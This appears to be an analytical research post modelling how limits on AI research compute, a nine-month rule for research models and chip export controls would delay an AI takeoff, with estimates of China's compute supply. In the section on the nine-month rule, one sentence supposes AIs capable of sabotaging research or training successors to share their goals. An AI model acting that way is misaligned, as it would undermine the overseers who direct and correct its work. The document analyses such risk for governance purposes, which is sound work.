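That is reassuring only while research labor grows about as fast as headcount. If AI agents made labor grow tenfold in a year, the same equation would give a reduction of about 28%. Research labor may already be growing roughly that fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3), probably mostly because of AI.

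Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would take roughly a four- to ninefold increase in labor, because software is only one input to progress and labor is only one input to software. Sustaining the faster pace would take even more labor, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers tenfold.

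Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI, putting its share below half after accounting for growth in Anthropic's R&D compute. Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand that compute because faster researchers can run more experiments. If this is right, compute still limits research to a large extent, and progress is closer to proportional to compute than Cotra's numbers imply. Outsiders can't settle the question because parts of METR's assessment are redacted.

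The model also assumes there is no software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their forecast as valid only until such an acceleration begins. Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show that it has begun, because the company's compute was probably growing too. But even a simple doubling of the pace shortens the delay from a given compute cut. With ln G twice as large, G is 196, and a tenfold cut in training compute causes a delay of about 5 months if software is unaffected.

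Epoch AI independently supported the projected slowdown in compute, arguing in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data center takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. With these delays, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than 2030. Epoch AI also expected that developers could keep growing their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would contradict Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the shares for training and experiments stay constant.

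OpenAI's projection departs from the old trend only around 2028, so compute growth in 2026 cannot yet confirm or refute it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that a shortage of compute or energy could stall progress, but that a stall is unlikely.

### What the horizon did in 2026

The measured horizon has already grown faster than forecast. Using an enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November update instead puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

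If a work week is 40 hours and a work month is 167, one-month tasks are about two doublings beyond one-week tasks. Two doublings take 7 months at the recent pace and 14 at the older one, which would put the 50% milestone between mid-2027 and early 2028. OpenAI's projected slowdown would have barely started by then, so most of the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear, although later milestones could still be years late.

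The faster doubling is also a problem for the model itself. For compute to explain it, the exponential growth rate of R&D compute would have had to roughly double too, from about fourfold a year to sixteenfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute rose only about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. More likely, the relationship between compute and the horizon changed. This could be because AI helped with research, or because developers expanded reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't do again once it takes up much of their compute.

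Some of the acceleration may come from the tasks used to measure time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain in about a year. Anthropic puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, at about four minutes, and METR puts that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, at an hour.

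But this can't explain the later growth. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025, is 5.3 hours. Getting from there to a work week in about a year takes nearly three doublings, or one every four months, on tasks well above the easy range. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the growth rate of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 2.3-fold error would shift a milestone by about four months at the recent pace. Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the growth rate. METR's update shortened the doubling time since 2023 from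 165 days to 131.

Estimates of long time horizons are especially uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Faisal.

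Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that METR-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

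If Naam is right, milestones that involve real research are farther away than METR's trend implies. Slower growth in effective compute would then delay them by more, because halving the growth rate doubles the time until a milestone arrives. The delay from a one-off cut would stay the same, since it depends only on how fast effective compute grows.

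## Cutting research compute once AI does AI research

When people do AI research, cutting a developer's compute reduces the experiments it can run but not its number of researchers. Once AIs do the research, the cut reduces both, because the researchers also run on compute. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of experiment compute times the fourth root of the number of researchers. With human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute then lowers research effort by a factor of 5^0.5 = 2.2. With AI researchers, whose number also falls fivefold, the factor is 5^0.75 = 3.3.

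The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would make takeoff about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It assumed that the developer cuts experiments, AI research agents and final training runs in the same proportion.

The AI Futures Project's estimate compares two developers that reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder. One freezes its compute and labor at that point, while the other cuts its R&D compute to a tenth and then freezes it. In reality, a developer would have kept adding chips, so the comparison leaves out the delay from the freeze itself, which can be long. With one forecaster's settings, the project's model puts superintelligence 1.33 years after the Automated Coder. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the gap is four years.

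### Deriving the factor of six

The derivation starts from how capability accumulates. Let Q be the effective compute behind a developer's best model, T the training compute it spends per year, and S its software efficiency. Each year's training adds T × S to Q, so the rate of progress, as a fraction of what the developer already has, is

g = T × S / Q

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, software gets harder to improve as it gets better:

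growth rate of S = R / S^b

R is research effort, which is proportional to R&D compute raised to the power a, the elasticity of research effort to compute. R also rises as AI gets better at research, but this cancels out when we compare two developers at the same capability level. The parameter b measures how quickly software gets harder to improve.

While T stays constant, Q ends up growing at the same rate as S. If S grew faster than Q, T × S / Q would rise until the two rates matched. Cutting a developer's compute by a factor of k slows its progress by some factor N. At any given Q, the restricted developer has 1/k of the training compute and progresses at 1/N of the speed. By the first equation, its software must be k/N times as efficient as an unrestricted developer's was at the same Q.

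Better software is harder to improve, so two things slow the restricted developer's software progress. Its research effort is lower by a factor of k^a, and each improvement is harder by a factor of (k/N)^b. Together they must equal the slowdown:

N = k^a × (k/N)^b, so N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))

With a = 0.67 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 1.17/1.5 = 0.78, and a tenfold cut gives N = 10^0.78 = 6.0. When the restricted developer reaches a given capability level, its software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the unrestricted developer's was at that level.

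The slowdown is larger at first. Just after the cut, training compute arrives at a tenth of the old rate, so capability grows ten times more slowly, while software progress slows only 4.7-fold. Software then improves relative to capability, and each unit of training compute adds more to it. Progress is about 7 times slower than it would have been by the time effective compute has doubled, and about 6 times slower by the time it has grown tenfold.

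If b = 0, software never gets harder to improve, and the slowdown is the loss of research effort, k^a. If b is very large, extra time yields almost no software improvement to make up for the missing training compute, so a tenfold cut slows progress tenfold. The table gives N for a tenfold cut at other values.

| Elasticity a | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 2 | b very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10 |
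| 0.67 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10 |

The formula relies on approximations, so the AI Futures Project also simulated the cut in its full model. At the model's median settings, the cut slowed progress by a factor of between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI was at the time. A cut two years before the Automated Coder arrived slowed progress by a factor of about 5.

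### Two shortcuts that give the wrong answer

Other takeoff models multiply software efficiency by all the training compute a developer has ever used. This works fairly well when compute grows smoothly, but poorly when it is suddenly cut.

One shortcut for modeling a tenfold compute cut overstates the delay. It reduces the training compute a developer has already spent, for example from 100 units to 10, so the developer's modeled capability falls tenfold overnight, as if it had deleted its best model. The developer would still have the weights, and could keep improving them and use the model for research.

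The other shortcut is to keep the 100 units and add new compute at a tenth of the old rate. Effective compute then doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, even though the developer has trained almost nothing with the new methods. Because software accounts for most of the growth in effective compute, the cut seems to slow progress by a factor of 2 or less. This understates the delay, because a better algorithm produces a better model only after the developer has used compute for training.

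Counting only new training compute avoids both errors but treats AI development as one endless training run. Developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example to change a model's architecture. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* estimates how much this slows a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long when the initial training run lasts 30 days, and three times as long when it lasts 100 days. A developer with a tenth of the training compute would need ten times as long for a run of the same size, so retraining should slow it more. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks a real tenfold cut would slow progress somewhat more than its model estimates.

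### When compute keeps growing

The proposed American rules would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to far less than the nine years you get by multiplying by six. They limit only the share of compute that goes to research, so research compute can still grow as total compute grows.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this case starting at the Automated Coder, assuming that total compute grows fourfold a year and that research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. In its scenario, a developer normally spends half its compute on capabilities research. A developer that starts a year late can follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute, because its total compute is by then four times as large. Cutting the share from a half to an eighth therefore delays the developer by at most a year. By the same reasoning, a tenfold cut delays it by at most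 about 20 months, the time total compute takes to grow tenfold.

The next table applies this model to a takeoff that would last 18 months without a cut. The last column replaces the square root with an exponent of 0.78, which reproduces the sixfold slowdown when compute doesn't grow.

| Growth of total compute | Takeoff after a tenfold cut, exponent 0.5 | Takeoff after a tenfold cut, exponent 0.78 |
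|---|---|---|
| None | 57 months | 108 months |
| Twofold a year | 40 months | 48 months |
| Fourfold a year | 33 months | 36 months |

With constant compute, the delay is 39 or 90 months, depending on the exponent, but with compute growing fourfold a year, it is 15 or 18 months. That elasticity, which forecasters work hardest to estimate, therefore matters much less than whether developers keep building data centers. A rule limiting research compute could itself change how much they build. Companies would have more computing power to sell to customers, which might pay for expansion, but investors might put in less money if new models improved slowly. To keep the slowdown factor constant while compute grows fourfold a year, regulators would have to cut the permitted share to a quarter of its previous level each year, from 5% to 1.25% after the first year.

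### Compute-share minimums

Alongside its 70% minimum for customers, the AI Futures Project would set a minimum for published safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to 25% once the publication rules worked. At 5%, little would go wrong if companies spent the whole share on capabilities. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause, although staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile AI-generated training data before the rule took effect.

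The think tank IFP suggested a similar reallocation in August 2026, but only once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. It notes that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. The slowdown factors here are also relative to an unrestricted takeoff, so a restricted takeoff could still be faster than current progress.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the permitted capabilities share from 5% to an effective 10%. The table starts from a developer that now spends 60% of its compute on R&D, as Anthropic did in 2025. The delays come from the simple model above, with fourfold compute growth and an exponent of 0.78, not from the AI Futures Project's simulations.

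| Safety compute that in effect advances capabilities | Effective capabilities share | Size of the cut | Slowdown if compute stays constant | Delay to an 18-month takeoff if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12-fold | 6.9 | 19 months |
| 5% of all compute | 10% | 6-fold | 4.0 | 14 months |
| 25% of all compute | 30% | 2-fold | 1.7 | 5 months |

Cheating has the same effect as leakage. A company that secretly uses 5% of its compute for capabilities research while reporting it as customer service doubles its capabilities share from 5% to 10%. Auditors would have to find that 5% within the 70% reported as customer service. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as privileged employees and supplementing their work with whistleblower interviews.

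If companies must publish everything, they may keep their production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve redactions. It also considers a version without full publication, in which auditors estimate how much each company would gain by using its safety findings in its frontier models.

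One commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that the only demonstrated example of such access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary. A company can cooperate while the findings do it no harm, then withdraw access when an audit would limit its training. Another commenter pointed to banking, where the law guarantees examiners' access. The figures in the table are based on an enforcement system that would need a similar law and doesn't yet exist.

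### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project recommends using either the compute shares or its rule that only models at least nine months old may do AI research, but not both. Either could be combined with a minimum for published safety research.

The effect of the nine-month rule depends on how much AI improves in nine months. Suppose AIs do all the research, and that without the rule their research productivity would double every three months. Models nine months old would then be only an eighth as productive as the newest ones. But the rule slows progress, which narrows the gap between old and new models. If r is the speed of progress under the rule as a fraction of full speed, and D is the number of months productivity takes to double at full speed, the two effects balance where

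r = 2^(−9r/D)

For D = 3 this gives r = 0.42, so progress slows by a factor of 2.4 rather than 8. The factor is 1.6 if productivity would double every nine months, and 4.3 if it would double every month. This rough calculation treats the speed of progress as steady over nine months, but it shows why the AI Futures Project expects the rule to have the largest effect in fast takeoffs. It also shows why people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since it would slow progress only a little if they are right.

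Under this rule, the public would probably have access to a model before the company used it for its own AI research, the reverse of the usual order. AIs would also take longer to become capable enough to sabotage research or to train their successors to share their goals.

A reader of the proposal raised two difficulties. Capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models are aligned, and it is hard to say when training ends. The second difficulty could undo much of the delay. If a company may keep updating a model without restarting the nine-month wait, it could bring an old model close to the frontier and still use it for research. If every update restarts the wait, companies could not even fix a fault without losing the use of the model for nine months.

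### Which part of takeoff each rule lengthens

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the compute shares add most of their delay at relatively low capability levels, unlike the nine-month rule. The simple model with constant shares helps explain why the compute shares follow this pattern.

In the *Risk Ceilings* scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. A developer with constant compute therefore spends about three-quarters of its time on the first half of the capability range, so most of the delay from a constant slowdown factor occurs there. A sixfold slowdown adds 90 months to an 18-month takeoff, 68 of them in the first half of the capability range.

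The imbalance is much worse if compute keeps growing. With fourfold growth a year, a tenfold cut at the Automated Coder lengthens the first half of the range from about 16 months to 33, but the second half only from 2.4 months to 2.9. By the time the restricted developer reaches the second half, its research compute has grown almost back to what the unrestricted developer had at that point. Making the cut only at the midpoint would reduce the total delay from 18 months to 7.5, but all of it would fall in the second half.

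The AI Futures Project calls time gained mostly at low capability "the opposite of what we want", because it considers the late stages more dangerous and the AIs available then more useful for safety work. It makes an exception for when companies can't protect their models from theft or distillation, since extra time at low capability then limits what competitors can take. Its proposal does let the government tighten the shares as measured capabilities rise, which would move some of the delay later.

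All this assumes that a government can tell when to start. The AI Futures Project modeled the compute shares as starting at the Automated Coder, but AI research may not become automated in such a recognizable step. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the author suspects that existing trends would still produce extremely powerful AI even if full coding automation never came. A rule that waited for the Automated Coder could start very late or never. Legislation could also take too long. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years from the start of the process, while another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

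### How well anyone knows the elasticities

The AI Futures Project estimated how software progress responds to experiment compute largely by asking AI researchers. Their answers suggest that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold today, an elasticity of 0.4. With b = 0.5, this elasticity gives a slowdown of 4.0 instead of 6.0. The elasticity should be higher during takeoff, when labor is plentiful and experiments are scarce. But researchers have never worked in those conditions, and they may be poor judges of how they would adapt to losing 90% of their chips.

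Estimates of b rely on historical data that is hard to interpret. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to software research come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some gains credited to better software may have depended on larger training runs. If so, software is harder to improve on fixed hardware than the estimates suggest, b is larger, and the slowdown is closer to ten.

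Researchers also dispute whether labor or compute limits AI research. They usually measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, extra labor can make up for missing compute, and when it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on AI developers using two specifications, which gave opposite results. Labor and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline, but the elasticity was about zero after accounting for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of frontier models. The data on research compute and wages were limited, so we can't be very confident in either estimate.

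In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that at this value, with a fixed amount of compute, software progress could speed up only about sixfold, however much labor AI supplied. In AI research, the ratio of labor to compute has changed by orders of magnitude over the field's history without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests that the two may substitute for each other more easily than labor and capital do in manufacturing.

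The dispute matters a lot for the speed of an unrestricted takeoff, but less for the effect of an even cut in R&D compute, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. A developer with a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth of the compute for experiments can't make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Substitution would help the developer much more if a rule limited only experiments.

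A restricted developer could also switch to research that needs less compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around a compute shortage, such as extrapolating better from small experiments and finding algorithmic ideas that need no experiments at all. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't model this shift. The possibility of such a shift is a reason to expect a slowdown below six, and its effect is opposite to that of the retraining problem. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

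*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck alongside labor and compute, though some of the work it cites implies that better algorithms will relieve it. If data is the scarce input, cutting compute would slow progress less than these models predict. The ban on training with customer data might then cause more of the delay than the compute shares, even though the AI Futures Project proposes the ban only to stop companies from evading the shares.

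## How long chip restrictions take to reduce usable compute

A ban on selling chips doesn't cut a developer's compute overnight. The developer keeps the chips it has and loses only the ones it would have bought next, so the loss starts small and grows:

compute now = compute last period − retired chips + new chips

A sales ban reduces new purchases. Suppose a buyer has 100 units of compute, retires none, and doubles its stock every nine months. It would normally buy 100 units in the next nine months. If the ban halves those purchases, the buyer will have 150 units at the end of that period instead of 200. On its old trend it would have reached 150 after 5.3 months, so it is 3.7 months behind.

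The table compares this with two other restrictions. One holds purchases at 100 units every nine months, and the other stops them.

| Months since the rule | Stock on trend | Purchases halved | Purchases stop growing | Purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 150 (3.7 months behind) | 200 (0) | 100 (9) |
| 18 | 400 | 250 (6.1) | 300 (3.7) | 100 (18) |
| 27 | 800 | 450 (7.5) | 400 (9.0) | 100 (27) |
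| 36 | 1,600 | 850 (8.2) | 500 (15.1) | 100 (36) |

Halving a buyer's chip purchases never puts it more than nine months behind, because its stock of compute would otherwise double every nine months and stays above half of what it would have been. A complete ban on purchases adds a month of delay for every month it lasts. These are delays in compute growth, and the delay in reaching a given AI capability also depends on how fast software improves.

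A restriction causes somewhat more delay when chips wear out, because the buyer also has to replace them. If a buyer with 100 units doubles its stock every nine months and loses a tenth of its chips over that period, it needs 110 new units to stay on trend. Halving those purchases leaves it 4.2 months behind after nine months, and stopping them leaves it 10.4 months behind.

Nine months is also roughly how long world chip sales take to double. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2023 rate, halving purchases would have put a buyer at most 4.6 months behind, so the same restriction now causes about twice the delay. Growth appears to have slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

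The limit also depends on what the buyer needs chips for. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If the buyer mainly wants to run agents and its capacity grows at the faster rate, losing half its new capacity delays it by at most about 5.5 months.

### Adding the leaks

Now suppose a government bans all sales to the buyer in the example, but the buyer stockpiled 50 units beforehand. It also replaces some of the purchases it would have made: 10% through smugglers, 20% by renting chips abroad, 10% from domestic factories, and 10% through licensed sales of older chips.

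| Sources available | Compute after 9 months | Months behind | Compute after 18 months | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9 | 100 | 18 |
| Stockpile | 150 | 3.7 | 150 | 12.7 |
| And smuggling | 160 | 2.9 | 180 | 10.4 |
| And rented chips | 180 | 1.4 | 240 | 6.6 |
| And domestic production | 190 | 0.7 | 270 | 5.1 |
| And licensed sales | 200 | 0 | 300 | 3.7 |

If the buyer can use every source, the ban has no visible effect nine months in. But the buyer can use its stockpile only once, and the other four sources supply half of what it wanted. The buyer therefore gradually falls toward nine months behind, as it would if the rule had halved its purchases.

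Adding up the effects of each leak separately ignores that a leak matters more when the buyer has fewer others, and that buyers can switch between them. After 18 months, losing its rented chips would delay this buyer by 2.9 months if every other source stayed open, but by 6.1 months if renting were its only source. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that tighter limits on renting could push Chinese firms toward buying or smuggling chips, and that more licensed sales could reduce their demand for rentals.

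Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, before the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Epoch AI reports that they had stored more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by then, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the restriction.

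### China's supply in 2026

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute by source, using chip sales, company reports and simulations. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, shows how far back losing each source would set Chinese developers if their compute doubles every nine months.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Setback from losing it |
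|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3 months |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2.2 months |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 5.0 months |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5.8 months |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Rentals are the largest and least certain source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts them between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is what journalists and company reports have documented, and the upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could have left to rent out after serving the leading American developers. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end.

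Estimates of chip smuggling depend on how much of it investigators miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, though this could be from 10% to 80%. A second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each sells. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

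A single criminal case can change such estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

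Two other estimates partly check the total. A second analyst at ChinaTalk started from the compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models and also got 2.8 million, but admits to a lot of guessing. A reader of the first estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals about 0.8 million H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

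Published estimates of China's share of world compute differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is about 10% of the compute sold since 2022, and ChinaTalk's total, which includes rentals, is about 14%.

Under American rules, legal sales could grow the most in 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200s. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 for Chinese customers by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. Nvidia later said it had the approvals and would restart. In May, the United States approved sales to ten large Chinese firms, but Forkast reports that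 those deals stalled while the firms waited for clearance from Chinese regulators. Beijing has also reportedly made some imports conditional on buying domestic chips. China's own import rules may therefore cause some of the shortage that seems to come from American rules.

These figures allow a rough projection for the end of 2026. To stay on a trend of one doubling every nine months, Chinese developers would need about 4.3 million more H100-equivalents over the year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000. If smugglers bring in another 480,000, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, and rentals stay constant, Chinese developers would end the year about 7 months behind trend. Adding a million H200s would reduce the gap to about 4 months. If they instead got no H200s and lost every rented chip, the gap would be nearly 11 months.

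The trend is the weakest part of this calculation, since it is based on the growth rate of world sales and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers' stock of chips would have grown without controls. The result also depends on the starting stock, because the same new chips are a smaller fraction of a larger stock. If the starting stock was 1.8 million instead of 2.8 million, the result falls from 7 months to about 5, and if it was 4.8 million, the result rises to about 9.

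### From the rule to the model

A ban can stop a shipment of chips on the day it takes effect, but those chips would not have been used to produce a finished model for months. King allows three to six months for testing and commissioning chips in a new data center. Assuming the developer would then have spent six months on training and post-training, the first model affected by the ban would have come out 9 to 12 months after the ban began, so models released earlier can't be used to judge whether it works.

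Loosening a rule takes longer to have an effect because buyers must first order chips. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, which brings the total wait for a new model to 15 to 18 months. By that estimate, the January 2026 decision on H200s could not have led to a new Chinese model before spring 2027, even if Beijing had approved every import immediately.

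This assumes that a data center is ready for the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one Chinese site by satellite. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later. A second followed in May 2026 and a third in August. Epoch AI expects a fourth to open in December 2026, after about three months of installing servers in the finished building, and a fifth in February 2028. A ban lasting from January to mid-2027 might not reduce the site's usable compute, because no new building would have been ready for chips during that time.

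Construction can go much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. A restricted developer that has money but lacks chips could have its buildings and power ready when the restriction ends.

### Rentals, chips and chipmaking equipment

A restriction takes longer to have an effect when more steps separate the restricted item from a trained model. The effect then lasts longer if the buyer is slow to find a substitute.

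| Restriction | What it reduces | First model affected | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental limits | Compute already in use | Any still in training when access ends | Half a year to buy chips, if someone will sell them |
| Chip bans | New chips | 9 to 12 months later | About 2 years to upgrade a chip factory, 4 to 5 to build one |
| Equipment controls | Growth in chip production | 20 to 26 months later | Probably until after 2030 for China's own advanced machines |

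Rental limits can have the fastest effect because they can take away compute that a developer already uses. By the estimates above, losing all rented chips would immediately set Chinese developers back 5.8 months. The November 2026 rule will probably cause a smaller delay. Data centers that already serve Chinese firms above its threshold and miss the 90-day license deadline "may face future export restrictions," according to Morrison Foerster, but that threat is weak for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

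Operators also have a lot to lose by complying. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new data center capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. In one deal, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, more than 25 times the rule's threshold.

Earlier guidance restricted chips already in use even less. Holland & Knight (2026) quote BIS as telling "bona fide" data center operators, without defining the term, that the guidance did not require them to stop using their advanced chips. The November rule also restricts new shipments, since exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The license requirement will take about as long to have an effect as an ordinary chip ban.

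Renters might get around a threshold by spreading their work across many small contracts. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted warned that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators would have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would expose many more ordinary customers to monitoring. The November rule counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one, but a customer renting from several unrelated companies under different names would still be hard to notice.

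Equipment controls act earlier in the supply chain than chip bans. They block deliveries of machines that chip factories need, such as lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for the machines. A blocked delivery therefore affects production 6 to 12 months later. Turning wafers into finished chips takes another five months, installing the chips takes three, and training a model takes six, so the total delay between a blocked delivery and its effect on trained models is 20 to 26 months.

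The effect then grows for as long as factories can't expand. In the first table, a buyer whose purchases stop growing is still on its trend after nine months, while one whose purchases halve is 3.7 months behind. After 27 months, the buyer whose purchases stopped growing is further behind, by 9 months compared with 7.5, and the gap between the two keeps widening. New equipment controls would therefore do little for a government that expects dangerous AI within two years, but might do more than anything else in the table for one that expects it in the 2030s.

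Older equipment controls already limit China's production. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so Epoch AI expects it to get no further than roughly the 5-nanometer generation before the end of the decade. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's output in 2026 comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is 23 million H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4%, even though it assumes Huawei makes two million chips that year, half a million more than Epoch AI assumes.

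### When chip counts mislead

H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which isn't always what limits their performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it moves data in and out of memory quickly. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models. If so, the H100-equivalent count understates how many AI agents those chips could run.

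Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 of them would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and half would use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 could be around 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed, or 3.2% by memory bandwidth. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

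Large training runs also depend on the connections between chips, so the first American controls, in October 2022, worked partly by limiting how fast exported chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same arithmetic speed as the banned chips. Measured by chip count, the controls barely restricted China in their first year. It bought over 116,000 H800s, about a quarter of all the compute it has bought legally, before BIS banned them in October 2023.

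Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's unit can communicate at full speed, but data in Huawei's system may have to pass through several shared and possibly congested links. Software that keeps related work on neighboring chips would help, but Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's.

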